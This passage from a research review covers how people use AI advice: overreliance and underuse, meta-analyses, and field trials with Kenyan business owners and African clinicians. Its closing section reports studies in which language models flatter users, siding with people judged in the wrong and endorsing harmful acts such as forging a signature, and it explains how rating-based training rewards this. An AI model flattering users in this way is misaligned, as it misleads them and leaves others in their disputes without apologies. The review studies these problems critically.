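Both are calibrated, and if each diagnoses the disease whenever the probability is above 50 per cent, each is right about 15 patients. Averaging their probabilities gives 65 per cent for the two patients they disagree about, so this rule wrongly diagnoses the disease in both and gets only 14 right. Diagnosing the disease only when both give 90 per cent would get 16 right, but nobody could know that without records of past disagreements, and the same rule would fail in a hospital where disputed patients were usually ill. Peng and colleagues found one kind of collaboration that comes with guarantees, in which one party intervenes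 only to correct the other's obvious errors.

### Overreliance and underuse

In practice, clients decide case by case whether to accept advice, and they can accept wrong advice (overreliance) or reject right advice (underuse). On yes-or-no questions, a person who keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees will be more accurate than the AI alone only if she overrules it correctly more often than wrongly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, likewise trace complementarity to each party's ability to correct the other's errors.

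In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) counted how often people rejected correct AI advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. They used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. The AI systems were right 77 per cent of the time. In 21 per cent of cases the AI was right and the person at first disagreed, and people then adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. In another 13 per cent the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their answer 80 per cent of the time. In 100 typical cases, people therefore wrongly overruled the AI about 14 times and rightly overruled it about 10 times. Their final answers were more accurate than they would have been without advice, but three or four percentage points less accurate than the AI's.

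Making advice more convincing can reduce underuse, but it can also cause overreliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. When the model's advice included a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without one. But physicians' resistance to wrong advice fell from 92 to 35 per cent. The gap between their rates of accepting right and wrong advice narrowed from 26 percentage points to 12. The physicians seem to have become more trusting without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Answers with and without citations may differ in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change.

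### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of older research. It analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human and the AI by 0.23. When the human was better alone, the combination beat the human by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

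One set of experiments tested people on two tasks, using the same design and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

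Giving all advice the same weight could produce much of the same split. Suppose everyone gives advice a weight of 0.3, and errors are independent. If the manager's error is 10 minutes and the AI's is 5, her combined estimate has an error of 7.16 minutes, which is worse than the AI alone. If her error is 5 and the AI's is 10, the combined error is 4.61, which beats both. She is no better at telling good advice from bad in the second case, but a weight of 0.3 suits an adviser that is less accurate than she is.

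Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Combinations did worse than the better party alone by 0.27 in tasks where people chose between set options, but did better by 0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain is based on only 34 effects and could be zero. The analysis also left out tasks that neither party can do alone, where working together may matter most. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that most of the systems were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, and predate the strongest language models.

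Newer systems have not reversed the result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated and continually updated successor by members of the same team, covers 1,955 effects and finds that humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those effects include a measurement of the AI working alone, and in these the combination scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. Results still vary enormously between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to any particular task.

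Two medical studies show that physicians can leave much of an AI system's help unused. In *RareLens* (2026), a system for rare diseases working alone succeeded on the complete task in 21.3 per cent of cases. Physicians using it succeeded in 10.0 per cent, and unaided physicians in 0.8 per cent. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 did worse than leading models did alone. If they had adopted every recommendation it gave them, they would have done better than they actually did, and better than GPT-5.4 did as they used it. The physicians and the model made complementary errors, and the physicians left out many good suggestions.

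### Designs that improve the combination

One remedy is to collect the human's judgement and the AI's separately. Berger and colleagues tested a design in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this using people's unaided judgements from the 10 datasets. The design beat ordinary advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

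The design works because the tiebreaker, a second person, has no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, about twice the rate at which advised people changed their minds. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people receiving advice. On these averages, the tiebreakers' good and bad decisions almost cancel out, so the design is about as accurate as the AI alone. It also needs a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. When the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, which the averages suggest happens in about one case in ten, nobody rechecks it.

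Other research supports combining independent opinions. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that groups mixing people and AI diagnosed written cases most accurately. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed a case before the AI wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and differed. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which wasn't significantly different from either AI-assisted score. The synthesis closed most of the usual gap between clinicians and AI, but there is no sign that it made clinicians better than the AI alone.

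Another approach is to give advice only when the client seems to need it. Noti and Chen trained a program on 6,250 earlier human predictions to judge when an algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. They then had 1,096 participants each assess 50 defendants. On a score that penalizes large errors heavily, people did better with selective advice (0.781) than with constant advice (0.770) or none (0.719), but worse than the algorithm alone (0.801). On a score that counts errors in proportion to their size, people with selective advice scored 0.622, slightly above the algorithm's roughly 0.60. Perfectly timed advice would have led to better results than the algorithm alone on both scores.

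Selective advice also influenced people far more than constant advice did, with an influence of 0.81 compared with 0.32. Good timing explains little of this, because advice given at random moments had an influence of 0.77. People may pay more attention to advice that comes rarely. The gain was also uneven across the people affected. Compared with constant advice, selective advice cut the share of law-abiding defendants whom participants wrongly classed as likely violators from 38 to 23 per cent, but raised the share of actual violators they missed from 42 to 51 per cent.

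Clients can also learn when to trust an adviser if they find out whether its advice was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 told participants the correct answers as they went along, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Where people received explanations without this feedback, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.31. Where they received both, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. It still makes sense, because explanations are of little use to people who never learn whether such explanations tend to be right.

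Feedback can help only where people find out how their decisions turned out. A manager finds out the same day how long an operation took, but a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. Feedback may also teach people mainly to defer to the AI. In three studies with detailed records, participants moved towards the better-performing AI over time when they had useful signals to learn from. This reduces the loss from ignoring a good adviser, but people who only copy the AI can't outperform it.

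Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement, since two parties can agree for different reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisers answered each one. The first recommended the option that the participant's measured values favoured but argued from a competing value. The second argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched both the participant's values and the option they favoured. Participants chose the second adviser most often, in 40 per cent of cases.

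This measures whom people want to consult, not who helps them decide well, and dilemmas like these have no set of correct answers to check against. But the preference is sensible for anyone who wants advice to add something. Suppose an adviser tells a devoted father to keep his family time because a better job offer may come later. The adviser agrees with his choice but doesn't support his reason for it. If he takes that agreement as further support for putting family first, he is treating an argument about his career as evidence about his children.

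### Reasons to keep a human decider

As AI improves, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to leave the decision with a human. In the next table, the manager's error stays at 10 minutes while the AI's falls. All columns except the last assume that their errors are independent, which favours keeping her involved.

| AI's error | Best weight on the human | Error of the best combination | Error if she gives advice a weight of 0.3 | Correlation at which she adds nothing |
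|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 7.07 | 7.62 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.47 | 7.16 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 7.03 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 7.01 | 0.1 |

When the AI's error is 1 minute, the best possible use of her judgement reduces that error by only half a per cent. If she keeps her old habits, her error never falls below 7 minutes, however good the AI becomes. People can also become less willing to correct an AI that has a strong advantage over them, an effect that Campagner and colleagues found in seven clinical case studies and called a "dominance trap". As AI improves, the case for having a human decide therefore has to rest increasingly on reasons other than accuracy.

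Of the reasons to leave a decision to a human, private knowledge is the one most closely tied to accuracy. The psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example is a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema until the week he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. A doctor may similarly know that a patient will not take tablets, or has just lost a job and will skip a costly treatment. Such knowledge keeps r low, and it can remain valuable however good the AI becomes at using its own information. But it is a clearer reason to ask the human for information than to let her decide. If she can tell the system about the broken leg, the system can take it into account. The case for letting her decide is stronger when she can't put what she knows into words, doesn't realize that it matters until she sees the recommendation, or has good reason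 not to disclose it.

Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but a weak reason to let that person overrule a more accurate system. Berger, Analytis and colleagues note that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer legally and ethically for a decision, and that European law calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. But someone can be accountable without making each decision. A hospital can answer for a diagnostic system it has chosen and tested, as it does for its scanners. If physicians lower the success rate from 21.3 per cent to 10.0, as in *RareLens*, about 11 patients in every 100 lose a good outcome so that a doctor can decide. And if the doctor can't tell right advice from wrong, she takes the blame for errors she has little control over.

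Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide, and this reason doesn't always weaken as AI improves. When a patient chooses between a longer life and a less painful one, the right choice depends partly on what she wants, so she isn't estimating a quantity that an AI could estimate better. Most people would say she has the right to decide, even if she decides badly. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues seemed to draw a similar line. They refused all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, but in 38 per cent of choices about which could act for them. This shows that wanting someone's advice is different from giving them authority, although the tasks were hypothetical and reluctance to delegate doesn't prove a right to decide.

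The argument is weaker when a professional decides for someone else. A doctor's authority over a diagnosis comes largely from being good at diagnosis, so a much better system undermines it. The patient can still demand a procedure she has reason to accept. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that a human and an AI can be complementary and still make many errors, or make more of them for one group of patients than another. It treats past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a procedure is reliable, alongside factors such as fairness and legal compliance. Having a human decide doesn't guarantee any of these, and an automated procedure with a right of appeal might sometimes serve the patient better.

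Error checking is the most practical reason to combine AI advice with human judgement. Suppose an AI is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and a human checker corrects a fifth of its 50 errors, or 10. To improve on the AI alone, she must wrongly overrule fewer than 10 of its 950 right answers, or about 1 per cent. If the AI improves until it is right in 990 cases, a fifth of its errors is only 2, so she must overrule fewer than 2 of its 990 right answers. People in the datasets assembled by Berger, Analytis and colleagues fell far short of this standard.

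However, counting all errors equally may be the wrong test, because some do far more harm than others. Ordinary advice led people to reject more right AI answers than the tiebreak design did, but also to accept fewer wrong ones. On the reported averages, ordinary advice is the better design if accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Similarly, a person who checks drug doses can be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy, as long as she catches the rare dose that would kill a patient.

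This supports a narrower role for the human decider than is usual. She would leave most recommendations alone and step in only when something is plainly wrong. Peng and colleagues found guarantees for this kind of collaboration. She would need to keep enough skill to recognize a lethal dose without the AI's help. It is unclear how long the checker has to be human, since *First, do NOHARM* tested teams in which one model revises another's medical advice. A second model trained on much the same text may miss the same errors, so a hospital choosing between a human checker and an AI one should compare which errors each catches, as well as how often each is right.

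## What happened when people were given AI advisers

To find out whether AI advice makes people richer or healthier, researchers have given AI advisers to business owners and clinicians and then tracked profits and patients' recoveries. Experiments that only mark people's answers against a key can't show this. Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The trials are therefore better evidence of how people use advice than of how good the advice can become.

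### Business owners in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a trial for which Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023. Most often, the owners farmed or sold food or clothes. The researchers gave 322 of them, chosen at random, access on WhatsApp to an adviser they had built on GPT-4, and sent the other 318 links to business training guides. They instructed the adviser to answer each question with three to five practical strategies, avoid costly ones, and give more detail on request. They warned the owners that some advice might be wrong, and urged them to describe their businesses in detail when asking for it.

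The researchers surveyed revenue and profit three times before the adviser became available and four times between its launch and early November. They detected no average effect. According to an earlier abstract on the Innovation Growth Lab's website, the data rule out gains as large as those in other studies of generative AI.

But the effect depended on how well the business had been doing. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10 per cent worse than those without it. Among the rest, those with the adviser may have done over 15 per cent better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. If the adviser made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least as large as the loss less than 1 per cent of the time, and one at least as large as the gain about 7 per cent of the time.

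Weak and strong owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, so the split seems to come from how they used those answers. When owners described the changes they had made, 41 per cent of the weaker ones without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising. The adviser raised that figure by about 12 percentage points among weaker owners, but did not raise it among stronger ones. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that everyone received a mix of generic suggestions, such as cutting prices, and ideas that suited their particular business. Stronger owners picked out the ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting gaming accessories to customers, and a car wash owner started selling cold sodas to people who were waiting.

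The researchers assigned the adviser at random, so they can say that it affected the two groups differently and moved weaker owners towards discounts and advertising. They can't be sure that those changes caused the losses, because they didn't assign the changes at random. Some of the control group were probably getting AI advice too. According to the trial's appendix, 36 per cent of all the owners used ChatGPT at least once a week, although the magazine article says that 80 per cent had never used any generative AI. If the appendix is right, the trial compared a purpose-built adviser with whatever the owners were already using, which would make the adviser's effects look smaller.

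The trial's main measure also counts only the owner's money. When a struggling shopkeeper cuts her prices on the adviser's suggestion, her customers save part of what she loses. The researchers had told the adviser to improve the owner's profitability, so the customers' gain was unintended.

### Members of the public judging symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford, shows in more detail how good advice gets lost between a model and its client. In the study, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and imagined that this was happening to them at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

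The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, some to use Llama 3 (which anyone can download and adapt) and some to use Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers). They told the rest to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. All four groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in roughly 43 per cent of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who weren't given a chatbot. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, nearly half of the others would.

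The models themselves knew the answers. The table follows the relevant conditions from the model to the participant's final answer.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Participants who named one in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

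On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points during the conversation and by at least another 34 when participants chose their answers. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were relevant. Participants had to choose among them, and 38.7 per cent of the conditions they listed were relevant, only slightly more than in the models' suggestions.

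The models were partly at fault. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one received advice from the model to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Patients also shouldn't have to know which symptoms matter. Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know, and Bean and colleagues think a medical chatbot will need to be skilled at interviewing too.

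Ordinary testing would have missed most of this. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations, far more often than people did. Its results in particular scenarios also barely predicted which ones people would struggle with. A developer who tests a medical adviser only on exam questions and simulated patients could therefore believe it works well when its users gain nothing from it.

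The participants were healthy, and real pain or fear might change how carefully someone describes a symptom. The study ran from August to October 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the scenarios when tested without a human user. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using those models would do better too.

### Clinicians in Nairobi and Kano

Professionals should find it easier than laypeople to describe a case to an AI adviser and judge its reply. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built an adviser called AI Consult for its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review the officer's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red warning before they can continue, but they make every decision themselves.

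*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who did or didn't have an AI tool to advise them. Independent physicians who read the visit notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. It prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. When Penda, which ran the clinics, called patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the paper's authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model.

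*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at the same clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and tracked 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group.

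Those raw figures are slightly worse for the AI group, but the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. The busiest clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

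A treatment failure rate of 2 per cent leaves little room for improvement, so a modest benefit is hard to detect. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting one in a setting like this would take more than 100,000 patients. Averages can also hide rare but important cases. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the tool had not checked her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

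Reviewers of the trial's records were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. But a tool that flags gaps in the notes can improve the notes without improving the care, and a reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell whether the care improved.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of a language model's feedback on care plans at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after reading the model's feedback. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but a software error left only 491 usable for the physicians' assessments.

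The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients and their diagnoses for 41 per cent. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests, but also to order extra tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. It did not lead them to detect significantly more cases of these conditions.

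This weakens the evidence from Penda's notes but doesn't refute it. The Kano plans never affected treatment, so the study couldn't measure whether patients recovered faster. The health workers there also said they would normally have referred 77 per cent of these patients to a physician, so many cases were beyond their usual work. Penda had refined its tool over many rounds with its own clinicians, and the tool's benefits grew after managers began encouraging people to use it.

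Clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to which reading is right. Every clinician who answered Penda's survey said the tool improved their care, and 75 per cent called the effect substantial. The health workers in Kano also overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful, even though physicians who saw the same patients found little benefit. A hospital that buys an AI adviser because its staff like it may be doing nothing for its patients.

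### Advice about personal problems

People also take personal problems to language models, and advice on these is harder to score than a diagnosis or a month's profit. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied what people do after a 20-minute conversation with an AI system. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that people reported following the advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. That isn't evidence that the advice made their lives better. Measuring that requires a comparison with people who had no such conversation, and enough time for the consequences to appear.

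People don't follow all the advice AI gives them. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues, who varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted badly justified advice. This gives people some protection, but a fluent model can usually produce a plausible reason for bad advice as well as good.

Companies hope to make such advice more useful by having models retain information about their users. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user. People's sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated use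 than on personalization. The two kinds of personalization affected how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. These results describe how people related to the chatbot, and five days is too short to tell whether anyone's marriage or friendships improved.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the top-voted reply and another popular reply to each of 50 requests for help with self-discipline on the discussion site Reddit. Raters with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, judged the four replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked both models' replies above the top-voted human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit.

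GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so progress on standard benchmarks may not carry over to advice, at least as raters see it. In a second study, the researchers had a language model find gaps in replies and revise them, and human replies revised this way did best overall. The model can add structure to a reply from someone who has struggled with the same problem and has experience the model lacks.

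Raters can only guess at long-term benefit, and nobody checked whether the people who had asked for help became more disciplined. A free reply from a stranger is also a much lower standard than advice from a good counsellor or a friend who knows the person. People may not choose the adviser that raters prefer. In a survey of 148 undergraduates by the same researchers, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friendly companion or an ordinary commercial chatbot than with a structured coach.

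### Why similar advice helps some clients and harms others

Suppose an adviser gives a shopkeeper four suggestions. One would raise her profit by 20 per cent, and the other three, including a discount, would each lower it by 5 per cent. If she picks at random, she can expect a gain of 1.25 per cent. If she recognizes the good suggestion and follows it, she gains 20 per cent, and if she always chooses the discount, she loses 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Otis and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. The average effect across many shopkeepers could be close to zero even though the adviser changes nearly everyone's profit.

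Now suppose a better model gives three good suggestions and one bad one. A shopkeeper who picks at random gains 13.75 per cent on average, but one who always chooses the discount still loses 5 per cent if it is on the list. Better advice helps her only if the adviser stops offering the bad option or persuades her that it won't work in her shop. Offering several options respects a client's right to choose, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision to her.

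Training doesn't guarantee that a client will choose well. In Kano, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers had been told to adopt only advice they agreed with. They followed about a third of all recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the helpful ones.

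At Penda, clinicians more often failed to use good advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the randomized trial and judged 92 per cent of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5 per cent in full and 57.3 per cent in part. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of those the clinician had ignored some or all of the advice. Clinicians may have known things about their patients that weren't in the notes, but that probably doesn't explain most of these cases.

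Knowledge of the particular situation seems to help. A cybercafe owner who knows her customers can tell whether they would rent gaming accessories, even if she knows little about business theory or AI. In the Kenyan trial, people who already used ChatGPT every week didn't benefit detectably more than the rest. Skill with AI mattered more in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), an experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The model raised average performance, but some people gained much more than others. Their competence in interacting with AI predicted who would gain, while their college grades and prior knowledge didn't. Skill with AI may have mattered more here because people learning a new subject have little local knowledge to draw on.

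Clients also differ in what they ask. The researchers in Kenya had shown owners how to describe their farm or shop, but questions still averaged about 14 words. That is too short to describe a business in much detail, and a model without those details tends to give generic advice, which is what hurt the weaker owners. An adviser can ask for more details, as the WhatsApp one had instructions to do, but this depends on the client having the patience to answer.

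Penda avoided the problem by removing the need for clinicians to ask for advice. In an early version of its tool, they had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. The later version reads the notes automatically and interrupts only when it detects a serious risk. Clinicians also seemed to learn from it, since the share of visits that triggered a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the first study. Better information is not always enough, though. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

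### Who is left out

The people with the least access to human advice are often missing from these trials. Otis and colleagues recruited owners through adverts on Meta's platforms. Their participants were 26 on average, and about 90 per cent had at least started college. The "weak" owners were weak compared with other young, educated people who were already online. The trial can't show whether an older trader with little schooling would be even more vulnerable to generic advice or would gain more because she has nowhere else to turn.

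The two trials also can't show whether advice in Swahili or Hausa is as good as advice in English or much worse. Bean and colleagues required their participants to speak English. The Kenyan adviser was instructed to reply in the language of the question but also to use simple English, and the published results don't compare owners by language.

There is more reason to worry about how well advice fits local conditions. Agweyu and colleagues warn that most of the text used to train language models comes from rich countries' health systems, so the models may misjudge which diseases are common in a poorer country and which tests a clinic can afford. Penda wrote Kenyan guidelines into its tool's instructions for this reason. Even in Britain, one of the Oxford study's models gave a participant part of an American phone number and then recommended Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line. Users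 would probably notice a foreign emergency number, but they may not notice when a model recommends a drug that local bacteria resist.

The model itself cost Penda little, about 4 US cents per patient in the randomized trial, or roughly $40 a day for a network with 1,000 daily visits. The earlier preparation took more. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and its staff spent months adjusting when the tool should interrupt. A clinic that keeps paper records can't use such a tool. A clinic also can't always use the most capable model. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason before answering, because advice that arrives after the clinician has explained the treatment is hard to act on.

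Individuals face different costs, and these trials provide little evidence about them. The Kenyan owners received the adviser as part of the study and were paid in mobile airtime for completing surveys. An owner who has to pay for her own data, and perhaps for a subscription to a better model, may use the adviser less or not at all.

The value of an adviser also depends on what the client would do without it. The British adults in the Oxford study had search engines, and did at least as well with those as with a chatbot. In sub-Saharan Africa, many patients have no physician to consult, because the region has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries. This shortage is the strongest argument for giving AI advice to less-trained health workers, who are sometimes the only providers in a rural clinic. The Kano study tested such workers,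 and the physicians who examined their patients saw little or no improvement in the plans.

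## How an adviser changes the beliefs and values of those it advises

Trials that count profits or recoveries assume that clients want the same things before and after the advice. But advice about a person's own life can change what the person wants, which makes it hard to say whether the advice was good.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move to another city for a better job. She scores moving 9 out of 10 for her career and 3 for time with her parents, and staying 4 and 8. At first she gives time with her parents 70 per cent of the weight, so staying wins by 6.8 to 4.8. Over several conversations, an adviser convinces her that her career matters more, and she reverses the weights, so moving wins by 7.2 to 5.2. She moves, and rates the outcome 7.2 in a survey. If the adviser had helped her act on her original values, she would have stayed and answered 6.8. An adviser judged by this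 survey therefore scores higher for changing her values, whether or not it had a good reason to.

We can't safely judge the advice by her original values either, because she may have put her parents first out of guilt, and a good conversation could have helped her see that. We need to know how the advice changed her.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. It mostly strengthens views that users already hold.

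Training on human ratings encourages a model to agree with its users. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but 60 per cent of the time raters choose the one that agrees with the user. The reward model, which learns to score answers from such choices, will score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The next stage of training magnifies the effect of this difference. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, training would ideally give each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.1, it ends up agreeing about 98 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal, and raters also reward accuracy, but a slight preference among raters for agreeing answers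 can still make the model much more likely to agree.

Little in the process corrects the habit later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that companies rarely observe outcomes that appear weeks later, such as regret or a repaired friendship. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep users engaged. Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being and measures outcomes such as regret. But measuring regret has the same weakness as the survey about the move, because a client whose values have changed may regret nothing.

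*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people on average, and 48 per cent more often on general requests for advice. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, including copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The 49 per cent average appears to be a difference in percentage points, since the Reddit posts were selected so that the human endorsement rate was zero.

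Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds. People whose behaviour was endorsed felt more in the right than those who were criticized, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those whose behaviour had been endorsed.

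None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Either way, the other person in the quarrel may miss out on an apology. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention that person's point of view.

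Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. Developers who train on such ratings will reinforce the flattery. Some participants described flattering models as "objective" or "honest", and the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

Making models disagree with users more often would not fix every problem with their advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four small, cheap models with the top-voted human advice on 11,565 Reddit posts about relationships. The models often recognized the same problems as the human advisers, but tended to validate the user's feelings instead of recommending action. In 153 of the posts, many about abuse or threats to safety, most replies urged the user to leave. The models recommended leaving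 about half as often as people did on these posts. Reddit's voters reward blunt advice, so they may set too high a standard for how directive a model should be. Even so, someone who asks whether to leave a violent partner may need firm support for leaving, and a model that has learned only to withhold agreement would serve her badly.

### Moral views

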